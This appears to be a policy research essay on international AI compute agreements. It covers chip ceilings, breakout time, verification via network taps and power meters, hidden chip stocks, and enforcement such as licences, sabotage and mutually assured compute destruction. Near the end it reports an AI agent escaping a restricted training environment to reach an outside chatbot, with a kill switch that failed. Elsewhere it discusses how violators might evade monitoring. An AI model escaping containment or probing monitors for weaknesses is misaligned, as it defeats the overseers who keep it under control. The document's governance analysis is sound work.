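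If converting the chips and restoring restricted links takes four months of the year, eight are left for training, and the ceiling for 10^27 FLOP rises from 80,000 chips to 120,000. If the violator also needs compute for experiments, one failed attempt and post-training, the total is about 2.7 times that of the final run alone, and the ceiling rises to about 320,000. But negotiators would have to halve the ceiling if they expected a violator to train in 8-bit arithmetic. They would have to cut it tenfold if 10^26 FLOP were enough for a dangerous model, which is plausible given how little compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. Together, those two cuts would lower the original 80,000 to 4,000. Even a ceiling of 320,000 is only about 1% of the American fleet.

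A single ceiling for every country would also erase the American lead, since the United States now has about seven times as many running chips as China. Scher and colleagues list this as a drawback of their proposal. Ceilings proportional to current fleets would preserve the lead, but if the United States kept 80,000 chips, China would get about 11,000 and have little reason to sign. Allies could also pool their chips, and ten countries with 80,000 each could finish the run in five weeks.

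### What 80,000 chips could still do

OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents by the end of that year. A national ceiling of 80,000 is less than a tenth of that, and demand has risen since. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's compute spending at about $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, and finds that it has grown fourfold a year.

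Still, a small fleet could run a basic chatbot service. DeepSeek served all its customers in early 2025 with an average of 1,814 H800s, and 80,000 H100s could run about 44 services of that size. At 1,100 tokens per second per chip, a plausible rate for a model like DeepSeek-V3, they would generate 7.6 trillion tokens a day. Split among a billion people, that is 7,600 tokens each, enough for perhaps a dozen short answers. This is an upper limit, because the chips also have to process prompts and would be busier by day than by night.

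Most other uses would have to stop. A reasoning model can use more than 10,000 tokens on one hard problem, more than a person's daily ration, and agents that work for hours use far more. The ceiling would also cover chips that companies now use to make images, choose advertisements and rank posts. A ceiling low enough to give a year's breakout time for 10^27 FLOP would therefore end most present AI service, measured by computing power, though many people who only ask a chatbot short questions might keep much of what they have.

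Chips that are good at inference and poor at training would ease the conflict. Because an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, a ceiling of 80,000 H100-equivalents would allow 533,000 H20s, which could generate as much text as 640,000 H100s. But H20s process long prompts slowly, and companies would need years to replace their current fleets.

Governments could instead limit how companies use their chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that frontier companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25–50% and lower prices for users. The rule would not lengthen breakout time, because a company that broke it could increase its research compute fivefold without acquiring more chips.

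### Sixteen chips outside, any number inside

Scher and colleagues avoid the conflict by placing their strictest limit only on chips that nobody monitors. Outside declared facilities, no cluster could exceed 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day and take five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. The draft gives two years because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. On either estimate, a single cluster of this size is poorly suited to a prohibited run.

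Several clusters together are more dangerous than one. Five clusters, with 80 H100-equivalents in total, could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year if slow links did not reduce their efficiency. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 5,000 clusters, and Rahman's simulations suggest that slow links would multiply the number of clusters needed for large runs. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast links or work together on one task, and it restricts research into distributed training that could take place outside monitored facilities.

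The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. A lower limit would be safer in theory but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They leave open lowering the limit to eight later.

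Larger stocks would go into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Parties would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Every site might, for example, have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them and use them remotely.

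The draft sets no ceiling on the stock inside those facilities. The United States could keep all 29 million of its running chips. Half of those chips could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two days if they could all work together. The council that governs the agreement could limit annual chip production to stop a party from building up capacity for a rapid breakout, but the limit would allow for replacements and modest growth, so it would not reduce the capacity that already exists.

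Scher and colleagues estimate a breakout time of a decade or more if the world scrapped both the chips and their supply chain, because a violator would first have to learn to make chips, "a lengthy and conspicuous process". They still chose the permissive version, which keeps existing models in use and gives countries a reason to join, since members could own chips without provoking a response from other states. They also believe that inspectors can track chips and verify their use, so they do not think a longer breakout time is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips".

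The first two reasons are good. The third works better against covert diversion than against open breakout, where the draft depends on other countries acting within days.

The decade is less secure than it sounds because it assumes that training methods do not improve. At the usual threefold improvement a year, the computation needed to train a given model would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would then take 1.7 × 10^22, and a permitted, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train it in a month. Methods would probably improve more slowly without large training runs, but scrapping the chips would secure a decade only if governments also stopped most research on training methods.

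### Four ways to shrink a stock

A ceiling can apply to all the chips a government holds or only to those it keeps in service. If it covers only chips in service, a government can comply by putting the rest in a warehouse, as Iran did with its surplus centrifuges. It could also destroy the chips, move them abroad or stop making new ones. How much breakout time each method adds depends on how quickly a violator could undo it.

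**Storage** is the easiest to reverse. Chips that inspectors have switched off and sealed in place need only power, testing and training software, so restarting them should take about as long as converting a working fleet. Chips in a warehouse have to go back into racks, which could take from a few weeks, as CoreWeave needed for new chips by late 2025, to four months, as xAI needed to build Colossus.

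Suppose the United States kept 80,000 chips in service and stored the rest at home. It then breaks out and reinstalls a million of the stored chips within two months, working at about ten sites at once. During those two months, the 80,000 chips complete a sixth of a 10^27 FLOP run, and the million then finish the rest in 24 days. The whole run takes less than three months, although the ceiling seemed to guarantee a year. Scher and colleagues would close this loophole by counting broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

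**Destruction** removes chips permanently, but new production can rebuild the stock. The industry probably sold about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 88,000 a day. The ceiling that would make a 10^27 FLOP training run take at least a year is less than one day's production. At that rate, a violator with a tenth of the world's production could collect a million H100-equivalents in under four months. Supply can also rise quickly. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI.

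Most countries could not do this openly, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and would presumably stop supplying a violator. China has its own, weaker supply chain, so destroying chips while factories keep running would constrain China much less than most other countries.

It would also be expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the American chips above the ceiling would be worth roughly $900 billion, although newer chips cost less for the same computing power. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. Governments would prefer storage mainly because it lets owners keep something of value, but chips that keep their value can still be used, so storage gives little protection.

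**Dispersal among countries** puts chips beyond the reach of a government that might want to seize them, but it cannot produce a one-year ceiling by itself. Spreading 40 million running chips at 80,000 per country would take 500 countries. If the roughly 195 existing countries received equal shares, each would have about 205,000 chips, enough for 10^27 FLOP in less than five months. A more practical version would place one party's chips in a neutral or rival country. This would add no time if the host cooperated with the violator, but the host could make the chips useless by cutting the power.

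**A halt to new production** reduces the stock only through wear. Owners usually replace AI chips after a few years because better ones are available, but without replacements they would keep the old ones running. Even if half of the remaining chips failed every three years, the American fleet would take about 25 years to fall to 80,000 chips. A halt is still useful because it ends growth of 2.6 times a year and makes destruction harder to reverse. If factories and staff stayed in place, a violator would probably need at least half a year to restart production, process the silicon, package the chips and install them.

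Closing the factories permanently would add years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing lengthens lead times by about a year. By that estimate, going from 80,000 chips to 8 million would add about two years, assuming the factories are still working. A country that also had to rebuild the factories would need much longer, particularly because only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But the closure would have to include some plants that make phone processors, because phone processors and AI chips share some manufacturing processes.

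The next table combines these figures into rough estimates. Nobody appears to have measured any of them at full scale.

| Method | What a violator has to do | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Chips switched off and sealed in place | Restart, test and convert | Days to 6 weeks |
| Chips in storage at home | Reinstall, test and convert | 3 weeks to 4 months |
| Chips on foreign soil | Win over the host or seize the site | Days, or never if the host resists |
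| Chips destroyed, factories running | Divert and install new chips | 1–6 months with access to factories |
| Chips destroyed, factories idle but intact | Restart production and install | 6–18 months |
| Chips and factories destroyed | Rebuild the supply chain | A decade or more, by the estimate of Scher and colleagues |

Only the ceilings in the last two rows could secure a year or more against a violator acting alone. Slowing the chips down, which the draft by Scher and colleagues also permits, is no substitute for a low ceiling, because a violator could remove a software speed limit in hours.

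### The case for more chips

The AI Futures Project reached almost the opposite conclusion. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China take joint control of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They then move all of these chips into data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the project expects 98.5% of existing chips to be located. Companies keep training better models under a limit on ability that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work on the safety of stronger ones.

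Meanwhile, the stock of chips grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, according to the scenario growth rates that Forethought quotes.

The extra chips are for what the plan calls safety taxes, the additional compute needed to build AI in a safer but less efficient way. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can check. Future designs may reason in a form that only the model can interpret, because that is more efficient. Kokotajlo's example is a safer method that needs ten times as much compute. If the stock grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months, and developers can then use the safer method without losing ability. At the slower rates after 2034, this would take between three and ten years, so the argument for extra chips is much stronger for the first few years of growth than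 for the rest.

Halting AI development also carries risks, according to the plan. Astral Codex Ten points out that arms agreements tend to collapse, and that the 1.5% of chips nobody finds could eventually power a dangerous secret project, though the AI Futures Project estimates that this is more than a decade away. Hidden chips would matter more under a very low ceiling. If the United States concealed 1.5% of its present fleet, it would have 435,000 hidden H100-equivalents, over five times the declared 80,000, and could finish 10^27 FLOP in about ten weeks. Kokotajlo would instead keep the monitored projects far enough ahead that no hidden project could overtake them.

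Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so adding monitored chips does not make hidden ones any safer. The two positions follow from different fears. A large monitored fleet helps against a rival that seeks an advantage, but it helps little if any sufficiently powerful AI, whoever builds it, could escape human control.

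### Dry tinder

Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piling up around a temporarily contained fire, where the fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The plan estimates that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. With a hundredfold increase in compute by 2033, an explosion following a failed deal would be 25 times as fast as in 2030. With another hundredfold increase by 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

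As chips spread during the 2030s, more companies and countries would also have enough to start a fast explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another might start one first.

For a prohibited run of fixed size, the effect is even larger, because computing time is inversely proportional to the number of chips. A run that would take a year in 2030 would take less than four days in 2033. By 2040 the formula gives less than an hour, but the real figure would be closer to a day because the weights must be updated one step at a time.

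The estimates for an intelligence explosion depend on two assumptions, one about how strongly compute speeds up research and the other that every part of the process gets faster. In Gan's model, the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute gives about 3.2 times the speed rather than five times. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's post objects to the second assumption because some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips will not shorten it. The table shows how an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 changes under each assumption.

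| Assumption | Deal fails in 2033 | Deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute gives fivefold speed | 25 times as fast (2 weeks) | 625 times (14 hours) |
| Speed grows with the square root of compute | 10 times (5 weeks) | 100 times (4 days) |
| Fivefold, but 1% of the year cannot be shortened | 20 times (18 days) | 86 times (4 days) |
| Fivefold, but 10% of the year cannot be shortened | 7 times (7 weeks) | 10 times (5 weeks) |

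Small fixed delays barely change the 2033 estimate but invalidate the one for 2040. With present methods, a thousand rounds of reinforcement learning take 10 to 14 days on a fleet of any size, so training three generations of models this way, one after another, would take at least a month. AI systems might find faster methods, but the delays would apply until they did. The 600-fold figure is therefore not a credible forecast, but an estimate of two weeks to two months is reasonable for 2033.

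That is still a serious objection. Kokotajlo's illustration in 80,000 Hours, a year that shrinks to about one month by 2033, is well within that range. How much the objection matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Forethought acknowledges that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

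### What the plan's authors reply

The proposal includes a safeguard against this problem, called mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Each country would keep a reserve in "cold storage" outside this arrangement, roughly in proportion to its fleet before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. Even if the destruction worked perfectly, it would remove only the chips added under the deal. The remaining stocks would be like those of 2030, which would be far too large to keep a prohibited run a year away.

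Forethought's alternative is to ban new chips and factories and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls the concerns behind it "very reasonable" and says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A along those lines. He accepts its central advantage, that if the agreement collapsed, the parties would need a long time to build the chips it had banned. In a discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project goes further, saying that a complete shutdown of AI development "might even be better than Plan A".

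He still has reasons to prefer growth in chips to better algorithms. Governments can reverse that growth by destroying data centres, but they can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. He also suspects that larger versions of familiar models are only slightly more dangerous, whereas safety methods that worked on them could fail on new kinds of AI. Forethought concedes part of this, since better software could leak to secret projects and chips are easier to guard, but it is unsure which path is safer overall.

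Its best argument for starting with few chips is that this choice is easier to reverse. Governments that begin with a freeze can allow more data centres later, though building them takes time. Reversing growth would mean destroying data centres and factories that their economies had come to depend on. For breakout time, that makes an early freeze the better choice. But a freeze in 2030 would come after several more years of growth, and the American fleet of 2026 is already about 360 times the size at which reaching 10^27 FLOP would take a year.

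## Could others detect a breakout and respond in time?

With fleets this large, an agreement that leaves the chips in place depends on other governments to stop a breakout before it succeeds. They have enough time only if

breakout time > detection time + decision time + response time

Detection time runs from the violator's first move until other governments know about it. Decision time is how long those governments take to agree on what has happened and what to do. Response time is how long their action then takes to stop the run. All three periods must end before the violator has a finished model, because copies of the weights would survive the loss of the data centre. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it notices a banned run only after the violator has trained and copied the model.

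Suppose other governments notice an open breakout within a day and spend two weeks deciding, the longest Heinonen allowed for the IAEA's board to act. For a secret violation, suppose they need three months to detect the run, the minimum he gave for detecting enrichment concealed at inspected sites, and another month to agree on the evidence. The table shows how much time would remain to carry out a response.

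| | One month to finish | One year to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Open breakout | 15 days | 50 weeks |
| Secret violation | None, because the run ends before anyone detects it | 8 months |

A year-long breakout would leave room for considerable delay, but with only a month, governments that deliberated for four weeks instead of two would have a single day left to respond. Detecting a secret month-long run would require much faster methods than Heinonen had for uranium.

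### When the sensors go dark

Open breakout is easy to detect. If a government expels the inspectors or disconnects their instruments, others know within hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation. Other governments could then act without first proving what the chips were doing. That would speed up the decision to respond, which is likely to take much longer than detection.

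Instruments also stop reporting by accident. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a technical mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The threat of detection deters much less if operators can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but inspectors who treat every malfunction as cheating will soon destroy the agreement with false alarms. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The checks would also need deadlines to be useful against breakout. If a site that stopped reporting for 48 hours counted as a breakout, for example, the violator could gain at most two days by claiming technical trouble.

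### Watching declared fleets

Instruments matter more when a violator keeps cooperating while it cheats. They could also reveal preparations for an open breakout, such as unusual test runs.

Cankaya's design, described in a working draft from MIRI, relies mainly on network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable. Each tap sits on the link between a pod of a few hundred chips and the outside world. It converts the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that do not reveal the content but would change if the content changed, and sends only the hashes to the other government. The operator keeps the original data. The other government can later pick hashes at random, and the operator must enter the data behind them into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre, some supplied by each side. These computers run the declared model again on the same input and compare the new output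 with the original. If the outputs match, the chips did the declared work. If they don't, the operator has to explain why.

Because inspectors choose at random, a few checks go a long way:

chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If half are false, as they might be when an operator has secretly moved half its fleet to training, five checks have a 97% chance. These odds don't depend on the size of the fleet. A violation large enough to finish within a month is therefore the easiest kind to catch, provided that the taps cover all the traffic and each check works. Inspectors would notice missing hashes at once, and how quickly they found false ones would depend mainly on how often they checked.

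Cankaya thinks engineers could build the system from existing kinds of components and install it in weeks or months. Deutsche Börse already uses 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. But nobody has done this for an AI fleet while facing a hostile government. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot of taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a testbed at Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to break the monitoring on racks of H100 servers and publishes the failures too. By comparison, the American fleet would fill about 290,000 racks at 100 H100-equivalents each.

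Astral Codex Ten estimates that monitoring technology of the kind Plan A needs is one to two years from ready. That seems possible for a first working version, but installing it across a national fleet would take more time. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as still in its infancy and short of talent and money. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is fairly optimistic that governments could verify some agreements, and argues that early research would reduce both costs and security concerns. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which would be $9 billion for the roughly $900 billion of American chips.

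Workload classification is quicker and cheaper. It uses software to infer from a server's behaviour whether the server is training models or serving users. In a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li that Cankaya describes, Anthropic's Claude classified workloads from measurements of power, memory, chip activity and temperature, and reported its confidence. Such software could raise an alarm within minutes. But its results are only probabilities, and they are less reliable for reinforcement learning because generating rollouts looks much like serving customers. The results are better suited to helping inspectors decide where to look than to persuading a sceptical government.

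Baker and colleagues would use power meters to check the totals. If a site uses more electricity than its declared work should need, the declaration is probably incomplete. The meters respond immediately, but the comparison requires good estimates of how much power each kind of work should use, and researchers have yet to develop estimates that rival states would accept.

Detection methods that rely on people could start soonest. On-site inspectors would notice the same day if technicians began reconnecting thousands of cables. Interviews and whistleblower programmes also need no new technology, though Baker and colleagues caution that their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Some AI companies might struggle to find enough staff who would keep a violation secret. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives,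 asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is less reassuring about countries where signing such a statement could end a career.

Speed remains a problem for all of these methods. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for computation that uses thousands of chips for months, but half of the American fleet might finish 10^27 FLOP in about two days. An inspection routine that catches a three-month run in its second month would miss a two-day run.

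### Better monitoring exposes more secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check might also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley uses the episode to argue that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific finding.

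He expects the same quarrel over AI. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors may ask about chip inventories, network links and how busy the chips are, but they would also learn how a lab organises its most valuable work. Fearing this, the inspected country holds back data, which raises more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI would make both violations easier to detect and secrets easier to extract from the same data, including data that a rival stored years earlier.

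Daley notes that monitoring could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A rival needs this information to calculate breakout time, and would need much the same information to plan an attack.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitoring collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's taps are meant to allow this, since only hashes and a brief verdict leave the site. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could go further by letting an operator prove that it ran a declared model without giving the raw data to anyone else's computers. They are still slow, and one system took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. Daley considers it still conjecture whether any of this would work against a hostile state.

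His argument applies most strongly to secret violations, where inspectors have to know what the chips are computing. To detect an open breakout, they need little more than a signal that their instruments are connected and their colleagues are still in the building. That signal reveals little, so countries that could never agree on detailed monitoring might still accept it.

### Chips that nobody has counted

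Inspectors can install taps only at sites they know about. The AI Futures Project puts the share of existing chips located at 98.5%, but it doesn't assume that one government would control all of the missing 1.5%. Its median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The scenario itself gives such a project around 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide. *Additional research for Plan A* calls this modelling a best guess and says that team members had different intuitions.

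The scale of chip smuggling gives a rough check on the AI Futures Project's forecast that 1.5% of AI computing power would stay missing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is around 3% of all the AI computing power sold by then, or twice the forecast share. Sales records would be a poor guide to where these chips are, but many may be in large data centres that inspectors could visit under an agreement. Locating 98.5% is therefore possible, though China would have to help count the smuggled chips.

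The next table shows what such stocks could train at 40% utilisation if good links connected all the chips.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of chips running today | 200,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| Secret project in Plan A | 500,000 | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |
| 1.5% of chips running today | 600,000 | 5 days | 7 weeks | 16 months |
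| Smuggled into China by end of 2025 | 660,000 | 4 days | 6 weeks | 15 months |

Real times would probably be longer. If intelligence agencies can find sites with 10,000 chips, a project with 200,000 would have to split them among more than 20 smaller sites to stay hidden, and slow links between the sites would delay a large run. A hidden stock of this size is still a serious threat if 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model.

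These times are shorter than the decade or more that the AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would need, because the table covers only one training run. The AI Futures Project is considering an intelligence explosion, which takes a long series of experiments and better models. In its scenario, monitored companies use about 100 million H100-equivalents for research, 200 times as many as the secret project has. If the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the secret project would need about 14 years to make one year's ordinary progress. It could go faster by copying the methods that Plan A requires companies to publish.

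One of the plan's authors estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal. A co-author estimates a chance of about 50% that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within its first ten years. These are personal guesses, but they suggest that governments should worry at least as much about responding to an open collapse as about finding the last hidden chips.

### Ways to stop a run

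Sanctions are too slow to stop a one-month breakout. They usually take months or years to change a government's mind, and the violator already has the chips, data and electricity it needs. They may still deter a breakout if governments agree on them in advance. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access, which would also let governments respond proportionately to smaller violations.

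Cutting off the supply of new chips has the same weakness, because the violator can train on the chips it already has. A cutoff would help more in a year-long breakout, when new chips could otherwise shorten the run. But export controls didn't stop smugglers from bringing China enough chips to perform 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks.

Licences could work much faster. Under Plan A, American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and vice versa. To stop a violator, the other side would stop sending messages. If each message were valid for a day, the violator's chips would stop within a day. This would be the best answer to an open breakout if the mechanism could be trusted, but Forethought warns that a violator might have secretly disabled it beforehand. Governments would probably also have to modify or replace most of today's chips first, and Cankaya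 notes that lead times for AI hardware are measured in years.

A government could also use such a switch as a weapon in a trade dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would guard against abuse but slow the decision, perhaps adding more time than the licence saves.

Without such a switch, rivals could turn to sabotage. Under the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states can deter one another this way even without a treaty. A state racing for dominance in AI endangers the others whether it succeeds or loses control of its system, so they threaten to disable its project. They could start with covert operations that spoil a training run and, if necessary, escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

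Sabotage can help even if it only partly succeeds. Disabling half the chips halfway through a one-month run would extend the remaining 15 days to 30. Disabling nine-tenths would extend them to five months, long enough for slower measures to begin to matter, but would require a large operation. Half of China's running chips would fill about 20 sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, so the attackers would have to disable 18 of the sites. Half of the American fleet would fill more than 70 sites of 200,000 H100-equivalents each.

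The table gives rough guesses at how soon each response would affect a training run after governments decided on it. Nobody has tried any of these responses on an AI fleet.

| Response | Time to take effect | Fast enough for a one-month breakout? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Months to years | No |
| Cutting off new chips | Months | No |
| Withholding licences | Hours to days | Yes, if the mechanism works |
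| Sabotage | Days to weeks, if prepared | Perhaps |
| Destroying data centres | Hours to days, if prepared | Yes, but with a risk of war |

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to make destroying the data centres quick and, if possible, bloodless. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend such distant sites for long. If the deal failed, each would wreck its own data centres as it left so that the other could not capture them, and both would fall back on the smaller reserves they had agreed to keep. According to Plan A, sites further from the rival would be more likely to cause a war over who controlled them, or to survive because nobody thought them worth attacking.

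Forethought doubts that governments would detect a violation soon enough. By the 2030s, the extra chips could speed up AI research so much that the violator could finish in a few days, or at least send its weights and methods elsewhere before losing the data centres. The violator could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse such work, but concedes that this would be tricky because people strengthening the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses.

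Destroying the data centres might also take too long. A violator that had planned ahead could disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to hold them. Forethought therefore suggests keeping each country's military well away from the region where its data centres are. A third AI power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up, for example, and only China could reach some of its data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

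Forethought worries most that a government able to destroy the data centres would choose not to. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attack, but here it would protect the violator. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying the American data centres meant losing its own. China would also end up weaker, since its computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, it would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax export controls on its chips, when far less money was at stake.

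One possible way to cut decision time to almost nothing is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. But this would remove the people who might recognise a false alarm, so it is a bad option while inspectors still struggle to tell cheating from a malfunction.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a missile launch, which both sides know radar can detect. Dangerous AI progress has no such signal, so the decision would fall to experts, who often disagree. Each government might also suspect the other of planning to use the threat for unrelated reasons. China, for example, might trigger the destruction because its economy depended less on AI chips. Short of destruction, the plan has no fixed procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, the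 American president and Xi Jinping argue over one by phone and threaten each other.

A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure. He thinks that openness about research, combined with the threat of destruction, would improve on the present situation even without a better procedure. He may well be right, but negotiations with no deadline could easily use up a month. The critics' point about signals is weaker for open breakout, because expelling every inspector is nearly as clear a signal as a missile launch.

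### When the violator is a firm

If a firm breaks the agreement against its government's wishes, the response can be much faster. The government can send inspectors into the data centres, order a halt and tell the utility to cut the power, all without consulting another country. Sites with their own generators would take a little longer to shut down. If the firm rents its chips, the government can also order the cloud provider to switch them off.

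The American government showed that it can act abruptly when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, complains that officials could restrict a leading model without notice and under unpublished requirements. The order concerned finished models, so it is only indirect evidence about stopping a training run. The senators also warned that such uncertainty would drive customers and allies towards Chinese systems, which could make a government hesitate next time.

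A government's willingness to respond is therefore less certain than its legal power to do so. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump agreed with Xi in September to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A government that valued its lead over China might let a firm finish a banned training run. Other countries would then effectively face a breakout by a state.

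OpenAI showed in 2026 how quickly a firm can stop training when it wants to. On 20 September, an AI agent escaped a restricted training environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its newest models, its second pause in three months. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, so a firm can evidently stop training without cutting off its customers.

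OpenAI has since tightened its rules so that staff halt the process if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Added to the alarm times from September, that limit implies less than 50 minutes from the start of an incident to the halt, assuming the equipment works. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

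This is only weak evidence of how quickly an unwilling firm could be stopped. OpenAI's rule works only if its own staff carry it out, and a firm that had chosen to break an agreement wouldn't halt its own run. It would also own the monitoring system and employ the people who read the alarms. The response time would depend on how quickly officials could learn of the run, obtain legal authority and reach the power supply at each site. OpenAI ordered its own pauses, so they tested none of those steps. But with half of its 2025 fleet, OpenAI would have needed 33 days for 10^27 FLOP, so a government that learned of the run in the first week and was determined to stop it would probably have had time. If the fleet has since quadrupled, half of it could now finish the same run in about eight days.
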